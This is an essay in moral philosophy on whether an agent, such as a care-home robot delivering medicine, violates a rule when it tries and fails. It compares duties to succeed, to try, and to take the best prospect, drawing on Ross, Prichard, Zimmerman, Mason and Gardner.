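# Whether a robot that tries and fails to obey a rule has violated it

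## The question, a worked case and the terms

A norm, or rule, requires, forbids or permits an agent to do something in given circumstances. People hold one another to norms, and engineers now also write them for robots and software agents, such as "deliver this by six", "keep out of private rooms" or "wait your turn in the queue". Most writing on such rules deals with agents that follow them or choose not to, but an agent can also try to do what a rule requires and fail. Whether that agent has violated the rule is an old question in moral philosophy. It also arises in law, when a contractor did his best and the roof still leaks. Logicians face it in formal theories of action, and roboticists face it whenever they have to score what a machine did.

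Two definitions from research on artificial agents lead to opposite answers to the question. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, which sets out what a robot would need to handle human norms, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community follow and demand that others follow. An agent shows compliance when it knows both of these facts and "tries to follow the instruction" because of them, whether or not it succeeds. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, which is about how an institution should treat agents that break its rules, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) define obeying a norm as acting as it prescribes and violating it as acting contrary to it, regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

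A robot has to bring a patient a pill. It sets off in good time and for the right reason, but gets stuck on the way. The robot has complied under Malle and colleagues' definition but not under Slavkovik and colleagues' definition, at least if the rule prescribes delivery.

Neither group had failed attempts in mind, which may partly explain the conflict. Malle and colleagues probably wanted instead to exclude agents that do the right thing by coincidence. Still, the conflict is more than loose wording, because their definition isn't limited to rules that only ask for effort. They state that "action" covers bringing about a certain outcome. So on their account, an agent can comply with a norm that requires a pill at the bedside even while the pill is in a lift shaft.

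A third view separates conduct from the reason for it, which the definition of Malle and colleagues combines. *Norms, Attitudes and Compliance* (Galoob and Hill, 2015) reviews a book by the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, who distinguish complying with a norm from breaching it and divide compliance into two kinds. An agent *follows* a norm if it does what the norm requires and takes the norm itself as its justification. It *conforms* if it does what the norm requires for some other reason. Ann, for example, conforms to the norm of promise-keeping if she keeps her promises only because her deity wants her to. Galoob and Hill think that an agent can comply with some norms, such as those on holders of public office, only by following them. But both kinds of compliance require conduct that fits the norm, whatever the agent's reason. The stuck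 robot has the right reason but not the conduct, so on this view it is in breach.

### A dose for room 12

Arguments about trying quickly become vague without a concrete case. In this one, a care-home robot has an order to get a dose of medicine to room 12 by 18:00, and it has four options.

| Option | Chance that the dose arrives in time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Take the lift | 0.6 | 1 |
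| Take the ramp | 0.9 | 3 |
| Call a nurse away from other work | 0.95 | 9 |

Each chance in the table is the probability that the robot's evidence supports when it chooses. An option's cost is a single number for everything it uses up, including time, battery charge and other people's work. Putting a nurse's interrupted round on the same scale as battery charge is a moral judgement, and someone has to make it before drawing up the table.

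Over a hundred such evenings, a robot that always took the lift would fail about 40 times, one that always took the ramp about 10 times, and one that always called the nurse about 5. If complying means that the dose arrives, then even a robot that always calls the nurse breaks the rule about one evening in twenty. If complying only means trying, taking the lift may comply just as well as calling the nurse, and it is not obvious what would stop a robot from always picking the lowest-cost option that still counts as an attempt. Taking the ramp instead of the lift adds 0.3 to the chance of success for 2 more units of cost. Calling the nurse instead of taking the ramp adds only 0.05 for 6 more units, which is twice the ramp's total cost.

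The interesting disagreements come from what happens after the robot has chosen, or from what it did beforehand. Each of these variants keeps the numbers and changes the story:

- The lift breaks down with the robot and the dose inside it.
- The robot goes to the wrong room, because the information it had about the patient was bad.
- The robot runs out of power on the way, because it neglected to charge earlier in the day.
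- The robot never sets off, although it has the order and could carry it out.
- Someone else, who knows nothing of the order, happens to deliver the dose in time.
- The dose arrives at 18:10.
- The order is for ten doses, and nine arrive by 18:00.

At 18:00, the patient in room 12 sees only that no dose has arrived, whether the robot broke down, went to the wrong room, had a flat battery, never left or is still ten minutes away. Any difference between these cases must lie in something other than the result. In the helpful stranger case, the patient does get everything the order was meant to secure, but the robot contributed nothing.

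### Norms, violations and excuses

The order to the robot is a norm in the broad sense given at the start. It would not obviously count as one for Malle and colleagues, because a single instruction from one nurse to one machine need not reflect a community's practice. Their narrower sense suits the study of social norms such as queueing. Where a norm comes from matters less to the question of failed attempts than what it requires, so "rule" can be used here as a synonym for "norm".

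A violation is a failure to do what an applicable norm requires, whatever the reason for the failure. This definition agrees with Slavkovik and colleagues on what the word means, but leaves open whether the robot violated the rule, because that depends on what the rule requires. If the dose rule imposes a *duty to succeed*, the robot meets it only if the dose arrives. If it imposes a *duty to try*, a sufficient attempt meets it even if the dose never arrives, so a robot trapped in a lift may have violated nothing. The dispute is then about what the rule requires rather than what "comply" means, and people can argue it from the wording of the order, its purpose, and what those who depend on it can reasonably expect.

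Deadlines show how much hangs on content. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, build a planner for agents that have both goals and norms. They write an obligation as a list of five items, ⟨o, a_con, a_sub, dl, c⟩: a mark that it is an obligation, the action that triggers it, the action it demands, a deadline counted from the end of the trigger, and a penalty for violation. Suppose the obligation comes into force at time T and expires at D, and the demanded action starts at t and lasts d. The paper allows two conditions for compliance:

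- the action starts in time: T ≤ t < D;
- the action starts and ends in time: T ≤ t and t + d < D.

Anything else is a violation. A robot that never sets off violates the obligation under either condition. A robot that leaves before 18:00 and arrives at 18:10 complies if it only has to start before 18:00, but not if it has to finish before then. Read literally, the formula also counts finishing at exactly 18:00 as too late. The condition on starting is about as close as this formalism comes to a duty to try, but it is a weak requirement, since a robot could meet it just by leaving its dock at 17:59. The model lets an agent act late or not at all, but not carry an action through and fail, because an action that runs to its end always has its intended effects. It therefore cannot represent the broken lift.

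Slavkovik and colleagues use the term disobedience for intentional violation, which they sort into four types. The robot that understands the order and decides to stay at its dock disobeys, but the robot in the broken lift does not, even if the rule demanded success. Their paper is not entirely clear about how to classify this second robot. It introduces unintentional violations as those that occur when an agent did not know of the norm, and this robot knew it. Later, though, the paper takes up a list of excuses from earlier work that includes lack of ability, which covers a broken lift, so an agent can violate a rule unintentionally even when it knows the rule.

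An excuse removes or lessens blame for a violation without making the violation right, whereas a justification makes it right, all things considered, not to follow the norm. If the dose is late because the lift failed, the robot has an excuse, but the delay is still not a good thing. If the dose is late because the robot stopped on the ramp to raise the alarm for a resident who had fallen, it has a justification and should do the same in that situation again. The examples in *The Power of Excuses*, an article on what excuses have in common, include tiredness, a looming deadline, duress and ignorance. Few of them apply to a machine unchanged, but ignorance does, and so does being unable to do what the norm requires.

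Partial compliance means that one agent meets a norm in part or to a degree, as with nine doses out of ten. As May (2021) explains in *Why Strict Compliance?*, political philosophers use the same phrase for a society in which some people act as justice requires and others do not, in contrast to the strict compliance that John Rawls assumed in his theory of a just society.

### Four questions instead of one

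People often answer "Did the robot violate the rule?" as though it were several questions. It helps to ask separately whether the robot complied with the rule, whether it tried to, whether it is to blame, and what should follow.

There is good experimental evidence that people confuse whether someone is to blame with whether they broke a rule. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw gave American adults short stories about someone who breaks a rule through no fault of their own. In one story, Doreen wants to keep to the 55 mph speed limit but drives at 60 because her speedometer reads low. In the first experiment, 92% of participants said that the person in the story should not be criticized. But only about half agreed that the conduct was in any sense incorrect, although all of them had just correctly answered what the limit was and how far the person had exceeded it. When Turri and Blouw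 asked a new group whether the person had broken the rules, 56% said yes.

The wording of the options changed this almost completely. When people had to choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% chose the first. In another experiment, 29 of 71 people denied that a ship's technician with a misprinted manual had broken the rules, then agreed on the next screen that he had broken them unintentionally. Turri and Blouw argue that saying someone broke a rule often implies blame, so people who do not want to blame him say that he broke no rule. This fits the result of a control experiment about a player in a chess tournament. When the story left out the details that excused him, 93 of 95 people said that he had broken the rule about time.

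These stories are closest to the robot with bad information about the room. Doreen believes she is keeping to the limit, whereas a robot in a broken lift may know that it is failing, so the numbers may not apply to that case. The experiments do undermine the use of intuition alone as evidence. Someone who feels that the trapped robot "didn't really break the rule" may have noticed something about what the rule requires, or may only be declining to blame the robot.

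Slavkovik and colleagues deliberately separate some of the questions. In their scheme, an institution first establishes whether there was a breach, then determines its type, and only then responds. They also separate the rules from the policy on sanctions, so a breach stays on record even when the institution waives the penalty. A care home that stopped recording late doses whenever the robot had a good excuse might never find out that the lift breaks down every week. The scheme has no separate step for whether the agent tried, so an attempt could count only as support for an excuse.

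Other systems don't take into account why a norm was violated. In the planner of Shams and colleagues, a violation carries a fixed penalty, which the planner subtracts from the value of the goals achieved. The penalty is the same whatever caused the violation, so it depends on whether the agent met the norm, not on whether it was to blame. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI planners respect unstated social norms, such as using a crosswalk, while they pursue an everyday goal in a simulated scene. Each plan gets one score of 0 or 1 for the goal and another for the norm, and a violation along the way counts even if the planner reaches the goal. Across 550 scenarios and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since overtaken), plans made with no hint about the norm achieved the goal 67.4% of the time and complied with the norm 24.7% of the time.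 This gap shows that scoring the two separately is useful. But both scores are based on the actions the model plans, so neither reflects bad luck in carrying out a good plan. Moreover, the goal and the norm are the same in the dose case.

The problem also arises in training. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that a reinforcement learner's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, does not by itself distinguish reward for intentions from reward for outcomes. Suppose the care home rewards its robot whenever there is a dose in room 12 at 18:00. The robot that took the ramp and met a blocked door then gets the same reward as if it had stayed at its dock. On the evening when a stranger brings the dose, the robot gets the full reward even if it stays at its dock.

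## What the rule demands: success, an attempt or the best chance

Whether to reward the robot for the dose or for the journey depends on what the order asked for. Moral philosophers have argued over the same choice since the 1930s, usually through the example of a borrowed book. In it, someone borrows a book on Monday and promises to return it by Friday. He packs it well and posts it on Tuesday, but it never arrives. The British philosopher W. D. Ross first held that the borrower has not done his duty, then nine years later held that he has. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman (2007) rejects both answers and defends a third.

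| Answer | The borrower does his duty if and only if | View of obligation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First | the book reaches the lender by Friday | Objective View: what one ought to do depends on the facts, known or not |
| Second | he aims at its reaching the lender by Friday | Subjective View: what one ought to do depends on what one believes |
| Third | he does what is most likely to get it there by Friday | Prospective View: what one ought to do depends on the prospects of one's options given the evidence |

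All three views use Ross's idea that an act can suit a situation more or less well. If someone has insulted Bert, an apology in person suits that fact very well, a message on his answering machine suits it less well, and a new car doesn't suit it at all. A *prima facie* duty is the act that best suits one aspect of the situation, such as a promise. An overall duty is the act that best suits the situation as a whole. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose has a prima facie duty to turn up, but if he can prevent a serious accident on the way, his overall duty is probably to do that instead.

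### Only success counts

The argument in Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, goes roughly like this:

1. The borrower promised that his friend would get the book, not that he would take a parcel to the post office.
2. A person does his duty under a promise only by doing what he promised.
3. So if the book doesn't arrive, the borrower hasn't done his duty, however earnestly he aimed at its arrival and however likely it was to arrive.

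The Objective View gives the same result. The most suitable response to having made a promise is to keep it in full, so the borrower's prima facie duty is to return the book. That is also his overall duty unless something outweighs it.

One objection is that the postman delivers the book, not the borrower. Ross replies that one act has many true descriptions. The borrower packed and posted a book, gave postal workers a few moments' employment and, if all went well, secured his friend's possession of the book. His act is right only under the last description. If the book burns in a railway accident, posting it wasn't enough to secure his friend's possession of it, so the act never fitted the description that would have made it right.

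It follows that a borrower who packs the book carelessly does his duty if it happens to arrive, and that one who packs it with great care doesn't if it gets lost. "Success and failure are the only test," Ross writes, though he admits that this is curious. He grants that the careful borrower deserves more praise, but treats praise as a separate matter from right and wrong. The borrowers' remaining obligations also seem to support him. The careful borrower must replace the lost book, so he can't have done his duty yet, whereas the careless borrower whose parcel arrives has nothing left to do, so he must have done his.

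This last argument is weaker than it looks, because having no duty left doesn't prove that one has carried it out. Suppose a neighbour notices the book in the borrower's hall and takes it back to its owner. The borrower no longer has to return the book, though he never returned it himself. The robot is in the same position when the stranger happens to bring the dose to room 12.

Zimmerman also thinks that the main argument begs the question, since anyone who holds that a good attempt fulfils the duty will deny step 2. He seems right, but Ross has a point about promises. Few people would say that the borrower whose book burned on the train *kept his promise*, though they might well say that he did everything he ought to have done. The dispute is about whether a promise creates a duty to keep it or a slightly different duty.

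### Prichard and the argument from ignorance

Ross (1939), in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a lecture from his book *Foundations of Ethics*, takes it all back. He had read Prichard (1932), in *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*, and found the reasoning so conclusive that he mostly just reproduces it. The central argument runs as follows:

1. Moral rules tell people to bring about changes, such as a sick man's recovery or a friend's having a true belief. Nobody can do this directly. One shouts, writes or posts something, and the change follows or it doesn't.
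2. If the Objective View is true, someone has a duty under such a rule only if some action open to him really would bring about the change.
3. Nobody can know this in advance. At most, one can think it likely.
4. So nobody can ever know that he has a particular duty, or do his duty because he knows it to be his duty.
5. But people think without hesitation that they have such duties. A driver coming out of a side road thinks that he ought to slow down, although he doesn't know whether there is traffic on the main road.
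6. So duties depend on the agent's thoughts about the facts, and not on the facts.

If the Objective View were true, a driver who slowed down and found the main road empty should conclude that he never had a duty to slow down. Hardly anyone thinks this way about precautions. Ross adds that the argument does not affect our knowledge of the rules themselves. One can still know that if one could revive the man by shouting, one should shout. But if the Objective View is true, one cannot know whether one has that duty here and now.

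The last step is weak because a duty could depend on the agent's evidence, however he judges it, rather than on the facts or his beliefs. Prichard and Ross pass over this option because they think that there are no probabilities in nature. On their view, someone who says that a man has probably fainted is expressing a state of his own mind, so a duty that depends on what is likely depends on what someone thinks.

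Prichard's second argument changed Ross's view of what we can have a duty to do. Consider a man who has become paralysed overnight and doesn't know it. When he sets himself to move his hand, he makes exactly the same mental effort as he did yesterday, but the hand doesn't move. Whether it moves depends on causal laws and the state of his nerves, neither of which he controls. Ross concludes that only the effort is really the man's own, so he can have a duty only to make that effort. Ross accepts that nobody can therefore have a claim to have his life saved by someone else, only a claim to the other person's effort to save it. Kant's argument against duties to succeed is similar.

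Zimmerman calls this the Attempt Thesis and notes that it doesn't depend on the Subjective View. Someone could think that people only have duties to attempt things and that the facts determine which attempts they must make. The Second Answer combines the Attempt Thesis with the Subjective View. On this answer, the borrower has a duty to aim to have the book arrive because he thinks his promise calls for this.

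His reply to the paralysis argument, probably the best thing in his paper, is that Ross confuses two distinctions about control. Control is direct if one doesn't exercise it by controlling something else, and complete if nothing outside one's control could prevent the result. Someone who turns on a light has direct control over his effort to move his hand, and through it indirect control over the hand, the switch and the light. But he doesn't have complete control even over the effort, because he might faint first and he didn't control whether he was born. If duties required complete control, there would be no duties, but if partial control is enough, people can have duties about lights and books as well as about efforts.

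Ross also gives two arguments of his own. The first is that a duty must be reasonable to do, and nobody would call it reasonable to post a book unwrapped because an alert postal worker might get it to its destination. The second is that people who fail in their duty are to blame, and nobody blames a careful sender whose book fails to arrive. Zimmerman answers that the first argument counts at most against the Objective View and doesn't establish the Subjective View. He objects to the second that if being blameless is enough to show that someone did their duty, there is never a violation to excuse.

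Zimmerman also objects to the Second Answer because the borrower's duty to aim at returning the book seems to depend on a duty to return it. He finds a possible reply in an earlier paper by the philosopher Elinor Mason. The borrower may have only a *reason* to return the book, and that reason gives him a duty to aim at returning it. Zimmerman doesn't see why the reason wouldn't amount to a duty to return the book whenever the borrower is able to act on it. Here he is mostly disagreeing about how easily reasons become duties, rather than refuting the reply.

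### Agents with terrible beliefs

The Subjective View has a worse problem, which Ross anticipated. He separates three things that an agent might have a duty to attempt: what suits the facts, what suits the facts as the agent takes them to be, and what the agent *thinks* suits the facts as he takes them to be. Ross chooses the third, so his view covers mistakes about morality as well as mistakes about the facts, such as a robot having the wrong room number on file. On this view, a man who sincerely believes that his situation calls for cruelty ought to set himself to be cruel.

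Ross calls this double subjectivity the strongest apparent objection to his account. He replies that the cruel man acts wrongly in other senses of "right", and that nobody should be content to do his duty in this sense alone. He adds that the man should be rather ashamed and try to improve his conscience. This reply helps less than Ross hopes, because he still holds that the man ought to do the cruel act.

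Zimmerman lists related difficulties with the Subjective View. Someone who knew it to be true could hardly be mistaken about his duties, would have no use for conscientious inquiry into them, and would have no duties at all if nothing struck him as suitable. The view also conflicts with the principle that people only have duties to do what they can, which Ross relies on in the argument about paralysis, because a man who is about to faint may believe that he ought to exert himself when he can't. Zimmerman quotes Terrance McConnell, who called Ross's conversion "one of the stranger episodes in the history of ethics".

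### The three drugs

Someone who rejects the Subjective View and returns to the Objective one can say, with G. E. Moore, that a driver who speeds through the junction and meets nobody is to blame for the risk but did nothing wrong. A case by Donald Regan and Frank Jackson makes this answer very hard to defend. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes Jackson's version, in which a doctor called Jill has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

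If B is the cure, the Objective View implies that Jill ought to prescribe B, but nearly everyone thinks that she ought to prescribe A. Unlike the driver, who might hope that he was doing the best thing, Jill knows that A isn't the best drug. If the Objective View is true, a conscientious doctor in her place will deliberately do something that she knows to be wrong, and we should admire her for it. Moore's distinction between wrongness and blame was not meant for cases in which someone knows that she is acting wrongly.

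Some philosophers still hold that the right act is whatever would in fact turn out best. Mason reports that Fred Feldman insisted on this when he described a case with the same structure. She concludes that the example isn't an argument by itself, although she sides with Jackson.

Zimmerman retells the case with roads. A doctor is driving to a patient. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of routes B and C takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but the doctor doesn't know which. She ought to take route A, even though it has no chance of being the fastest. So "do what is most likely to be best" is wrong as well, and the Prospective View needs a different formula. An act is a prima facie duty if it gives the agent the best prospect of doing what suits some aspect of the situation, and an overall duty if it gives the best prospect of doing what suits the situation as a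 whole. Zimmerman doesn't settle whether to rank prospects by expected value, by how little risk they carry or in some other way.

The Third Answer tells the borrower to do what is "most likely" to get the book there because, in the simple story, the book either arrives by Friday or doesn't. When there are no degrees of success, the option with the best prospect is the one with the highest chance of success. That may no longer hold if the borrower has also promised to return the book in as good a condition as he can. If courier A will deliver it in pretty good condition, while one of B and C will deliver it in slightly better condition and the other will mangle it, and he can't tell which is which, he ought to use A, even though A has no chance of delivering it in the best condition.

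The Prospective View faces a serious objection. If B is in fact the better courier, then using B would be keeping the promise, and nothing could offer a better prospect of keeping a promise than keeping it. Zimmerman replies that people only have direct duties to do what they can do intentionally. The borrower can use B intentionally, but he can't intentionally keep his promise that way, because he doesn't know that B is the better courier. Zimmerman calls this restriction on duties plausible but doesn't claim it is self-evident. Without it, the Prospective View turns back into the Objective View.

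What an agent ought to do depends on what its own evidence supports, even if the agent believes otherwise. If the care home's records list the wrong room for a patient, a robot relying on them ought to go there, while a nurse who has just seen the patient moved ought to do something else. A robot that ignores a correct record on a hunch does wrong even if it believes the hunch. A robot may also have had an earlier duty to check the record. Neglecting that duty was wrong at the time, but it doesn't change what the robot's evidence supports now.

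Holly Smith adapts the three-drugs case into an objection to the Prospective View. In Mason's account, a doctor called Harry has three treatments, each of which might work. He doesn't know the probabilities, only that the worst outcomes are, in increasing order of badness, losing the use of a foot, the left hand and the right hand. A better-informed colleague tells him that the first treatment isn't prospectively best. It seems that Harry should still choose it, and so should do what he knows to be prospectively wrong. Mason replies that the objection fails against any version of the view on which prospects depend on the agent's own information, since the colleague has only told Harry what is prospectively best given the colleague's information. That reply seems to protect Zimmerman too, but it does so by tying duty quite closely to the particular agent's ignorance.

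### What the lender has a right to

Philosophers often hold that rights and duties come in pairs. A lender has a right that the borrower do something if and only if the borrower owes it to the lender to do it. Suppose the borrower is returning a book by courier. The evidence favours courier A over courier B, but A will lose the book and B would have delivered it. If the Third Answer is true, the borrower ought to use A. The lender then has a right that he use A, but no right to get the book back.

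Zimmerman accepts this. The lender has an *interest* in getting the book, but her right is only that the borrower choose, from the options he could intentionally take, one with the best chance of returning it. He therefore violates her right if he uses the worse courier, even if the book arrives, but not if he uses the better one and the book is lost. To make this easier to accept, Zimmerman returns to the doctor on the road. Suppose she tosses a coin between routes B and C and happens to get the fast one. The patient gets help sooner than he would have by route A, but he can reasonably be furious if he finds out about the coin.

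The coin shows that people have a right against reckless risks. It doesn't show that this is their only right, and the example of money gives reason to doubt that it is. Someone who borrows $100 surely discharges the debt only when the lender has $100 back. Zimmerman accepts this in one sense of "debt", but denies that the borrower's *duty* is to get the money to the lender. He also denies that the lender has two rights, one to the money and one to responsible conduct. If she had both, the borrower would face a dilemma whenever the only method that would work was one that his evidence counted against. But such dilemmas may not be a serious problem, provided that a borrower who follows the evidence and fails is not to blame.

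What about the replacement copy? Zimmerman's answer is that duties can recur. When the borrower learns that the book was lost, the lender's continuing interest and his new evidence give him a new duty to do what offers the best prospect of getting a book to her. So he may have to send another copy although he did his duty the first time. It makes no difference whether he was careful on Tuesday, and the two accounts compare like this:

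| Book arrived? | Evidence that it arrived? | Duty to send again, for Ross in 1930 | Duty to send again, for Zimmerman | Lender's right to another sending, for Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row describes a borrower whose book arrived but who has good reason to think it didn't. Zimmerman says he has a duty to send another but doesn't owe it *to the lender*, who already has her book. The third row is harder to accept, because the lender has no book, and a false delivery receipt is enough to take away her right to one. The equivalent in the care home is a patient whose dose went astray while a faulty sensor reported it delivered. Most people would want to say that the home still owes him his medicine.

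### Trying to do well by morality

Mason (2017) argues in *Do the Right Thing* that there are several useful senses of "right" and that philosophers needn't choose among them. The objective sense picks out what would actually be best, and the prospective sense picks out what a reasonable person would do. Both describe an ideal, and neither is an instruction to the agent. Only the subjective sense gives an instruction that an agent can always follow, which Mason states as "try to do well by morality".

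She doesn't expect this to be helpful in the way that a cake recipe is helpful. No general instruction could be, because people need such different advice. It only has to be something that the agent can act on from where he stands. "Do what you believe is best" also seems to pass that test, and she has three reasons for preferring "try":

- People can't always get at their own beliefs. Some lie buried under bias or self-deception. If someone firmly believes one thing but suspects that deep down he believes the opposite, the instruction to do what he believes best leaves him stuck.
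- Beliefs alone don't tell anyone when to look for more information. An investor who only wants money needs to know the likely returns, whereas one who wants to act morally should also find out what the companies do. What is worth finding out depends on the aim, and someone who is trying has one.
- A set of beliefs is a snapshot, but trying goes on. Parents who try to be good parents don't fix a list of acts in advance. They watch what happens, ask for advice and adjust when they get it wrong.

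To try, in her sense, an agent must know it has a goal, stay ready to notice what bears on that goal, and take appropriate steps towards it. It doesn't have to pay constant attention, put in all its effort or have any confidence of success. To deal with terrible beliefs, she holds that an agent can be subjectively right only if it is "in the right ballpark", with a rough grasp of what really matters morally. A sincere fanatic follows his conscience, but he isn't trying to do well by morality, because he doesn't know what morality is.

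In her book *Ways to be Blameworthy*, Mason (2019) says that to act wrongly is to fail to try hard enough. Björnsson and Bykvist (2020), in their review of the book, like the general idea but doubt that she has said enough about what trying is. They point out that she lets agents rely on their own judgement of what is appropriate, within limits that she doesn't specify. She also says that an agent is trying if it does what it believes is most likely to achieve its goal well enough. But a half-hearted person can deceive himself about what that is. Björnsson and Bykvist suggest that someone is really trying only if concern for the goal governs what he does and trumps his other ends.

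In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects more bluntly to duties to try, siding with the early Ross. If morality only told people to attempt to keep their promises, everyone could obey it perfectly without anyone ever keeping one. An attempt can also be so slight that trying to mail the book might consist of a rebellious "stirring of will" that makes it slightly harder to throw the book into the fire. The borrower could then honestly say that he tried but failed because his effort of will wasn't strong enough.

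The man at the fireplace isn't a problem for the Third Answer, since burning a book offers no prospect of returning it. Mason's account seems to exclude him too, because he takes no steps towards his goal. But it may not fully rule him out. According to Björnsson and Bykvist, she allows that for someone in bad circumstances, such as depression, trying might consist merely in thinking that one should do something, without then doing it, which is not far from a stirring of the will. So a duty to try is of little use until someone says how much trying is sufficient, and the robot that rolls off its dock at 17:59 raises the same problem as the man at the fireplace. Piper's other point, that everyone might try and nobody succeed, also applies to the Third Answer, but mostly as a theoretical worry, because people who always take the option with the best chance of success will usually succeed more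 often than people who don't.

### Promising only to try

A person who gives an order or makes a promise can also choose its wording. Pruss, a philosopher who discussed the question on his blog in 2020, thinks that "I promise to try to return it" is not an ordinary promise to perform the action of trying, though it looks like one. Suppose that he promises to try to phone someone tomorrow, and tomorrow he phones her by accident. If he had literally promised to try, he would have to phone her again on purpose, which is silly. Or suppose that he promises to try to email a paper. He presses "send", and the software reports that a temporary fault stopped the email but has now cleared, with an option to send it. If he clicks "No" because he has already tried, he breaks his promise.

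Pruss admits that there are easy ways around both cases, but the cases lead him to propose a distinction between an ordinary promise and a promise to try. Someone who promises to do something gains a reason to do it, tells the listener that it will happen, and has a duty to apologise or compensate if it doesn't, even if he isn't at fault. Someone who promises to try also gains a reason to do the thing, not merely to attempt it. But he tells the listener only that he will make a reasonable effort, and he owes an apology or compensation only if he doesn't make one.

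If that is right, an agent under a duty to try should still aim for the result. If an engineer gives the robot the goal of *having tried* to deliver the dose, the robot will click "No".

According to D'Cruz and Kalef's *Promising to Try* (2015), the point of promising only to try is to warn the other person that you might fail. If a friend promises to fetch you from the station at five and an earthquake destroys the road, it hardly matters whether he promised to come or only to try. But if his car often won't start, he shouldn't promise to come. Promising to try lets you know that you should have another plan. Similarly, an Olympic luger whose daughter wants her to promise a gold medal can honestly promise only to try. The case is different when a car salesman takes a deposit on Friday and promises to *try* to hold the car until Monday, because the only obstacle is his own willingness to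 sell it to someone else.

Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, generalizes from the salesman's fault. He argues that when it is entirely up to someone whether he does a thing, it is always wrong for him to promise only to try, because that disguises a choice as a matter of circumstances. D'Cruz and Kalef disagree. They argue that a child who doubts she can live without ever lying may honestly promise to try never to lie again, even though it is up to her whether she lies. Both sides could agree about most of what the robot does. If a lift works six times out of ten, "I'll try" gives the nurse fair warning. But it is up to the robot and its operators whether it charges its battery in the afternoon, so promising only to try to charge it would repeat the salesman's fault.

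### The robot that takes the ramp and fails

Now suppose the robot takes the ramp and meets a blocked door, so there is no dose in room 12 at 18:00. We can't determine its overall duty without knowing how much the dose matters. Let *v* be the value of a dose that arrives in time, in the same units as the costs. Zimmerman doesn't say how to compare prospects, so we can use the simplest method, which is to multiply *v* by the chance of success and subtract the cost.

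If success is the only test, the robot hasn't done what the order, considered alone, required. Its overall duty depends on facts that it couldn't have known. If the lift would have worked that evening, it ought to have taken the lift, at a cost of 1. If only the nurse could have got through, it ought to have called the nurse, as long as *v* was above 9. If nothing would have worked, it couldn't have delivered the dose and so had no duty to deliver it. The best it could have done was to stay at its dock and save the battery. This is the three-drugs problem again, and a good reason not to use the Objective View to decide what the robot should choose.

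If aiming at delivery is enough, the robot has done what the order required, assuming that a robot can aim at anything. It has also done its overall duty if it believed the ramp was the best option all things considered. But the same would be true of a robot that took the lift because someone had entered the wrong figure for the lift's reliability and the robot never questioned it.

The Third Answer has a less expected result. Considered alone, the order demands the option that is *most likely* to get the dose there, and that is the nurse, at 0.95. So the robot fell short of the order when it chose the ramp, and would have done so even if the dose had arrived. Overall, things look different:

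| Option | Expected value minus cost | Best option overall when |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | *v* is below about 1.7 |
| Take the lift | 0.6*v* − 1 | *v* is between about 1.7 and 6.7 |
| Take the ramp | 0.9*v* − 3 | *v* is between about 6.7 and 120 |
| Call the nurse | 0.95*v* − 9 | *v* is above 120 |

For most medicines, *v* presumably falls in the wide range where the ramp is best, so the robot did what it ought to have done overall, even though the door was blocked. For a drug that keeps the patient alive, *v* could easily exceed 120, and then taking the ramp was wrong whether or not it worked.

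It may seem harsh that the order, considered alone, always requires the nurse. A footnote in Zimmerman could soften this. He says that if one courier is extremely expensive and another is only slightly less likely to deliver the book, the borrower may have no duty to use the expensive one. The choice between the nurse and the ramp is similar. But if burdens count even when the order is considered alone, we need a standard for how much burden excuses how much risk, and the Third Answer doesn't provide one.

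The three-drugs case is about what an agent should choose, all things considered, so it doesn't show that a single rule can't demand a result. A care home can judge the robot's choice by its prospects and still record the order as unfulfilled whenever the dose doesn't arrive. Zimmerman would resist this, because he thinks that someone who asks what they ought to do wants a single answer. But a nurse who checks at 18:00 whether the patient has had his medicine isn't asking what anyone ought to do.

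If the robot reaches the blocked door at 17:40, it makes little difference to what it should do next which answer is true. On Ross's early view, it still hasn't done its duty. On Mason's view, it is no longer trying if it just stops there. On Zimmerman's view, the blocked door is new evidence, so the robot now has a duty to take whichever option has the best prospects, which may well be calling the nurse.

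## Whether there can be a duty to succeed

If Zimmerman or Ross in his later work is right, nobody ever has a duty that only a result can satisfy. The legal philosopher Gardner (2004) disagrees in *The Wrongdoing that Gets Results*. He thinks people can have plain duties to succeed, which they violate if they fail, however hard they tried. He first separates reasons to succeed from reasons to try, and then attacks an argument he finds in Kant.

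### Reasons to try and reasons to succeed

Gardner argues that some reasons to do something are reasons to succeed, not just reasons to try. In his example, he has several reasons to phone his mother on her birthday, but he reaches her by accident when he presses the wrong memory button while trying to ring someone else. One of his reasons was that the call would express his love, and an accidental call doesn't do that. Another was that she was expecting to hear from him, and now she has. The second was therefore a reason to succeed, which he could satisfy without trying. A robot would likewise satisfy a reason to deliver a dose to room 12 if it went there to collect laundry and happened to have the dose in its tray.

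Someone with a reason to succeed at something usually also has a reason to try. If a man has a reason to ring his mother and her line is busy, he has a reason to ring again, until he gets through or it turns out that ringing won't work because she has gone camping. The principle behind this, which comes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, is that someone with a reason to achieve something has a reason to do whatever would be enough to achieve it. If trying would never be enough, the reason to succeed provides no reason to try.

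Now suppose a man who can't swim is on a remote clifftop, with no boat or telephone, and sees another man drowning in a stormy sea. The non-swimmer has no reason to try to save him, since no attempt could work. But Gardner thinks the non-swimmer still has a reason to *save* him, which is that the man needs saving. Gardner's evidence is the horror of the situation, since the non-swimmer could walk on untroubled if the impossibility of a rescue cancelled the reason.

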